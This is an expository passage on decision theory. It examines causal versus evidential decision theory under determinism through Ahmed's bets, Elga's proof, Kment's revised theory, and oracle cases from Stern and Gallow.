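Raising her hand has a causal value $9 higher than lowering it for every value of p, so CDT recommends the bet she is sure to lose. Being slightly unsure of determinism makes little difference. If she is 99% confident that P will match her act in the way just described, raising her hand has an evidential value of −$0.89 and lowering it has an evidential value of $0.89, but the $9 difference in causal value stays the same.

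A two-boxer can give the familiar reply that if Suzie raises her hand and loses $1, she would have lost $10 by lowering it, because P would still have been false. This reply relies on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if Suzie had lowered her hand, we imagine a world with the same past until just before the act. Then a "small miracle" that breaks the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing, makes her lower it. P is still false in that world because it concerns only the distant past and the laws of the actual world.

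The reply is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. A human predictor could have been wrong, but Suzie could lose $10 by lowering her hand only if something broke laws that she is certain hold. It is hard to see why an outcome she knows the laws rule out should count against an act. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* compares Suzie's raising her hand to betting that one is not making that very bet.

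### Letting the past vary instead

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to the instruction to hold fixed whatever the agent can't control. Suzie can't control the past or the laws, but she can control her hand. Since the past and the laws together logically determine what her hand does, she can't hold both fixed and still compare two acts.

Lewis's account keeps the past and lets the laws vary. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 for keeping the laws and letting the past vary, so that if Suzie had acted differently, the past would have been slightly different all the way back. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that, on this view, a counterfactual version of CDT advises Suzie to lower her hand, as Ahmed wants. Ahmed objects to relying on a kind of dependence that isn't causal.

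Kment shows that holding the laws fixed instead of the past doesn't solve the problem, because Billy can offer the same payoffs on a different proposition, Q. Q is true if the *actual* past, together with *whatever laws hold*, determines that Suzie lowers her hand. She still knows that Q is true if she lowers it and false if she raises it. But if she follows Dorr, she holds the laws fixed, and therefore Q as well, whichever act she supposes. She again calculates that raising her hand is $9 better, even though she is certain to lose the bet if she raises it.

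### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act gives a causal theorist all the answers she wants. The proof covers every theory that values an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. These theories include EDT and the usual versions of CDT. Elga requires only that these probabilities obey the ordinary rules and that the supposed act has probability 1.

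Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws holds. The agent thinks D more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that, given D, she now raises her hand. She can raise her hand or not. Elga considers two problems she might face, with the same credences in both.

In the first case, she bets on the laws. She wins a prize worth 1 if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she doesn't raise it and D is false. Since she thinks D is probably true, it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

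The second is a Newcomb problem about the past. She receives a large prize, M, if H is true, and a small prize, T, if she doesn't raise her hand. H being true corresponds to the million being in the opaque box. She can't influence whether H is true, and not raising her hand is better by T either way. A two-boxer should therefore say that she shouldn't raise her hand.

If D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. This rules out two combinations, which get probability 0 in the table. The letters stand for her other probabilities on each supposition:

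| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she does not | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first problem, raising her hand is worth a and not raising it is worth d + f. The obvious answer therefore requires

a > d + f.

In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and not raising it is worth Md + T. The two-boxer's answer has to hold however small T is compared with M, which requires

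a + b ≤ d.

The first condition makes a greater than d and the second makes it no greater than d, so no probabilities can satisfy both.

For example, suppose her credence is 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H. To take both boxes, in effect, she has to keep her credence in H at 0.5 whichever act she supposes. If she supposes that she raises her hand, all of the 0.5 she gives to H being false must go to cases where D is also false, so affirming D is right with a probability of at most 0.5. If she supposes that she doesn't raise it, all of the 0.5 she gives to H being true must go to cases where D is false, so denying D is right with a probability of at least 0.5. Denying the laws then looks at least as good as affirming them, even though she is 90% sure of them.

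She could instead keep the probability of D at 0.9. Then H is at least 0.9 probable if she supposes that she raises her hand and at most 0.1 probable if she supposes that she doesn't. That gives the right answer to the bet on the laws, but in the second problem it amounts to taking one box.

### Which assumption to give up

The argument assumes that both situations are possible, that the two verdicts are correct, and that one way of supposing acts applies to both problems. It also assumes that supposing an act never gives probability to the two logically impossible combinations. Philosophers have questioned all of these assumptions. Evidential decision theorists reject the second verdict, as they reject taking both boxes. Elga mentions that one could resist the first by saying that our choices do influence what the laws are if determinism is true. This is less strange if laws only summarize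 everything that happens, including our choices.

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren blame the standard treatment of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if anyone had acted differently. One of their repairs adds impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same although the agent acts otherwise. This lets her affirm the laws. But as Kment notes, it doesn't help Suzie, because P also stays the same and raising her hand is still $9 better. Sandgren and Williamson handle her case with a separate rule, under which an agent ignores an outcome if she is certain that it and the act together would break the laws.

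Kment tests that rule by adding a coin, already tossed, that landed heads with probability 0.4. The agent now wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. She knows that P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so she will win with probability 0.4 by raising it and 0.6 by lowering it. But winning and losing are both possible with either act, so the rule excludes nothing. The causal values are 0.6p + 0.4 for raising and 0.6p for lowering, so causal decision theory recommends raising, even though she is less likely to win that way.

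James Joyce suggests that if D is true, the agent has no real decision, because only one of the acts is open to her. On this view, she should choose on the assumption that D is false. Kment answers with a bet on determinism. If determinism is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting on it wins nothing and betting against it wins $1. Someone who followed Joyce's reasoning would consider only the case where determinism is false, so she would bet against it to win $1, even if she was almost certain that it was true.

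### Fusco's reply

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that the agent still has the same credences when she acts. Deliberating shifts her credences about her own acts, as it did for the man in Damascus. If she treats the true laws as an excellent predictor, her credences about what they predict will change too, including her credence in H, the proposition that D predicts that she will raise her hand. She can therefore start with the same credences and end up with different ones when the prizes differ.

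Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 for her in Hoboken if the predictor expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the predictor expected her to go. The woman starts out 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw it. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, and staying looks better as she becomes more confident that she will stay. In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in her bank account if that predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going is better by $5 whatever the prediction was. The woman ends up almost certain that she will stay in the first problem and go in the second.

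The example shows that credences can change in this way, but it doesn't contain the conflict Elga found. The woman's initial credences already support staying in the first problem and going in the second. In Elga's problems, changing the agent's credences doesn't help as long as she holds H fixed. Let h be her current credence in H. By the same reasoning, affirming D is right with probability at most h, and denying it is right with probability at least h. This is true for every h, so she never reaches credences that favour affirming the laws.

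If the predictor is human, the woman can hold the prediction fixed and suppose that she acts against it, since the predictor would then have been wrong. But laws that implied a false prediction wouldn't be laws. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different and thinks that the practical question doesn't depend on it, but it does when the bet is about the laws.

Fusco has a better answer to someone who insists that the agent face both of Elga's problems at once. The agent then makes a single decision in which the prizes add up, and not raising her hand dominates only if T is larger than the prize for being right about the laws. If T is smaller, two-boxers are not committed to either act.

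### Kment's revised theory

Kment starts from the idea that an agent should accept every fact her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. She should never consider worlds where those facts differ, so she can't use Lewis's small miracles. If the facts might rule out an act, she should evaluate it on the assumption that they don't. An act's value is therefore its expected value *given that it is compatible with everything she cannot affect*.

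Suzie should lower her hand. Lowering it has a value of $1, because it is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is true. Raising it has a value of −$1, because it is compatible with them only if P is false. In the bet on the laws, she should usually affirm laws that she thinks probable.

Kment's theory recommends one box or two in Newcomb's problem depending on whether the agent thinks that facts outside her influence determine her choice. If she is certain that they do, assuming that an act is compatible with those facts is the same as assuming that she performs it, so the theory recommends one box, as EDT does. If she is certain that they don't, it recommends both boxes, as CDT does. If she is unsure, an act's value is a weighted average of its values under EDT and CDT.

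Kment thinks this handles both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's bets correctly, but very little doubt about indeterminism is enough to make one-boxing the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks the two acts equally likely and that R is 0.99 whether or not anything determines her choice. She should then take one box if she is more than about 0.2% confident that something outside her influence determines her choice, and few two-boxers are sure enough of indeterminism to fall below that threshold.

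The theory also brings back the misleading correlation in the smoking lesion. If Susan is certain that the past and the laws determine whether she smokes, and has no further clue such as a noticeable urge, the theory gives the same values as evidential decision theory, −35.5 for smoking and −6.2 for abstaining. With her earlier figures, it implies that she should give up a harmless pleasure if she is more than about 45% confident of determinism. It seems wrong for her decision to depend on that confidence, since the lesion does the same damage whether or not determinism is true.

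Kment discusses a related objection. Suppose an agent is sure that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999, but doesn't know which. Under the theory, she should take both boxes. If she becomes sure that the past gives one of the acts a chance of 1, the value of taking both boxes falls from 501,000 to 11,000, with R at 0.99 and a credence of 0.5 in the million. Kment replies that the drop is unsurprising, because her credences given that each act is possible also change abruptly. This explains the drop but will persuade only those who already accept that she should use those credences.

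Nor does the theory always recommend affirming laws that the agent thinks probable. Kment imagines three possibilities:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| The laws in question hold and determine that she denies them | 0.6 |
| The laws in question hold and determine that she affirms them | 0.1 |
| They do not hold, and nothing determines her act | 0.3 |

Affirming the laws is compatible with the second and third possibilities and right in the second, so its value is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Denying them is compatible with the first and third and right in the third, so its value is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. She should therefore deny laws that she is 70% sure of, which Kment finds plausible on reflection. The theory thus avoids Elga's proof by contradicting both of his verdicts in some cases.

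### News from the future

An agent can also know an outcome without knowing what will determine it. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, uses "foreknowledge" for a belief about the future that the future events themselves cause. Its source, which might be a time traveller or a crystal ball, is usually called an oracle. These cases matter even if oracles don't exist. As Stern points out, some people trust psychics, and a decision theory should be able to guide their choices too.

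In Stern's example, smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs:

```
smoking → black lungs → cancer
```

A woman would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. An oracle tells her that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she should smoke, because she already knows that her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Black lungs screen off smoking from cancer, so smoking would give her no further evidence that she will get cancer. Under Lewis's version of CDT she should also smoke, but under some other versions she should abstain, because her chance of cancer would still be higher if she smoked.

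According to Stern, it is hard for a causal theorist to justify smoking here on principle. Smoking causes cancer regardless of what the woman knows, and CDT is supposed to base choices on what acts cause. Huw Price (2011) uses cases of this kind to argue for a modest subjectivism about causation. If what counts as a cause depends partly on what the agent knows, the oracle's news can change whether she should treat smoking as a cause of cancer. Christopher Hitchcock instead changes the order of the calculation. Under the usual causal formula, the agent updates her credences on everything she knows before supposing an act. Hitchcock proposes that she first suppose that she intervenes to perform the act, and then update on the oracle's news.

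### A sticker and a broken door

Gallow uses a Christmas story to show that the order matters. There are two presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has to put a decorative sticker on one of them, and an oracle tells her that the present she puts it on will turn out to contain the toy.

Before hearing this, she gave each of the four combinations of toy and sticker a probability of 1/4. On Hitchcock's proposal, she first supposes that she puts the sticker on her own present, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either present. She then updates on the oracle's news and becomes certain that the toy is hers. If she instead supposes that she puts the sticker on her sister's present, the same update makes her certain that the toy is her sister's. She should therefore put the sticker on her own present.

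If she follows the usual order, she updates first and then supposes an act. After she updates, either her own present has both the toy and the sticker, or her sister's has both. Supposing an act doesn't move the toy, so it is hers with a probability of one half wherever she puts the sticker.

Gallow defends this answer. The sticker doesn't affect what is in the presents, and anyone who could see inside them would think it foolish to pay to choose where it goes. Hitchcock's proposal treats a misleading correlation as a reason to act. The toy and the sticker become correlated because the oracle reports their joint effect, just as Muggsy's height linked two unrelated genes.

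Stern finds the same fault in Hitchcock's proposal and discusses an example by Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A woman sees in a crystal ball that her door will be broken down tomorrow morning. If she kicks it down herself, which would hurt a little, the probability that the burglar will pick her house is only 1 in 1,000. If she doesn't, she should be nearly certain that he will come. Hitchcock's proposal therefore tells her to kick the door down, although this has no effect on which house the burglar picks.

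Stern's solution is to treat the foreknown fact as an intervention too. The woman deliberates as if something from outside the story were going to break her door, whatever she or the burglar does. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 for both acts, so she has no reason to hurt her foot. She doesn't have to believe any of this. In Stern's view, a genuine choice must be independent of whatever the agent already has evidence about, and the rule secures that independence while she deliberates. The three approaches differ as follows:

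| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Usual causal formula | Update on everything known | Suppose the act |
| Hitchcock | Suppose the act | Update on everything known |
| Stern | Update on ordinary evidence | Suppose the act and the foreknown fact together |

Stern notes that the new rule may be the start of an argument against CDT, because the rule abandons the standard way of learning from evidence. But the broken door case doesn't require the new rule. If the woman updates first and then applies the usual causal formula, holding the burglar's choice of house fixed, she should not kick the door, because kicking it only adds pain, whatever she believes about the burglar.

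Gallow also objects directly to Stern's rule. Someone can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds that outcome fixed while supposing that she takes the $1, she still ends up $100 richer. Taking $1 then looks just as good as taking $100, which is plainly wrong.

### Known is not the same as unavoidable

Gallow thinks Stern's smoker makes a similar mistake. Suppose almost nothing except smoking blackens people's lungs. If she smokes, she will have known from the oracle that her lungs would blacken, but it won't be true that they would have blackened whatever she did. Someone who watched her smoke and die would say that her choice killed her. If she found herself abstaining, she should start to doubt the oracle or her memory of what it said. In this version, she shouldn't take the prophecy for granted while she deliberates, and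 she should abstain.

Stern also considers a version in which a gene that protects against cancer can blacken the lungs. On Gallow's analysis, the advice in this version is unstable, as it was for the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. If the woman leans towards abstaining, she will suspect that she has the gene and that smoking would do no harm. If she leans towards smoking, she will think that smoking is probably what will blacken her lungs.

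Foreknowledge can also make an act look better the more the agent expects to perform it. In a case that Gallow discusses, a pauper has to go into battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour, and a 10% chance otherwise. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Let his life be worth 10 and his savings 1, and let p be his credence that he will buy the armour. If he buys it, he survives without his savings, which is worth 10, but going without it would have been worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he doesn't buy it, he survives with his savings, which is worth 11, whereas buying it would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The causal values are therefore

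U(buy) = 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

U(do not buy) = 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p.

Buying is better if p is above 0.2 and worse if it is below. Gallow considers this dependence on the agent's expectations a real fault in CDT, but cases with predictors already have this problem, so foreknowledge doesn't raise a new one. This seems right about instability, though some people will still find it absurd for a man to buy armour when he knows he will survive.

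### Which facts to hold fixed

An agent can hold some facts about the future fixed when she supposes that she performs an act. For example, an oracle tells her that a fair coin will land tails, and she is offered a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. If she values the bet by the coin's chances, it is worth $25, and she will accept a bet that she knows she will lose. Gallow concludes that she should hold the result fixed, since her bet has no influence on how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −$50, and she declines. The pauper can't hold his survival fixed, because it may depend on the armour.

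On this view, the agent should hold a fact fixed if her act has no influence on it, whether the fact is past or future and whether or not she knows it. That rule works for coins, burglars and Christmas presents, but she can't apply it fully if she believes in determinism. Her act influences neither the past nor the laws, yet Elga's argument shows that if she thinks the laws probable, no supposition can keep both at their current probabilities. Her lack of influence is a reason to hold both fixed, so it gives her no basis for choosing which to vary. She can still take both boxes against a human predictor, who might have been wrong, and lower her hand when Billy offers his bet. But she lacks influence over the past in both cases, so she needs some other reason to treat them differently.
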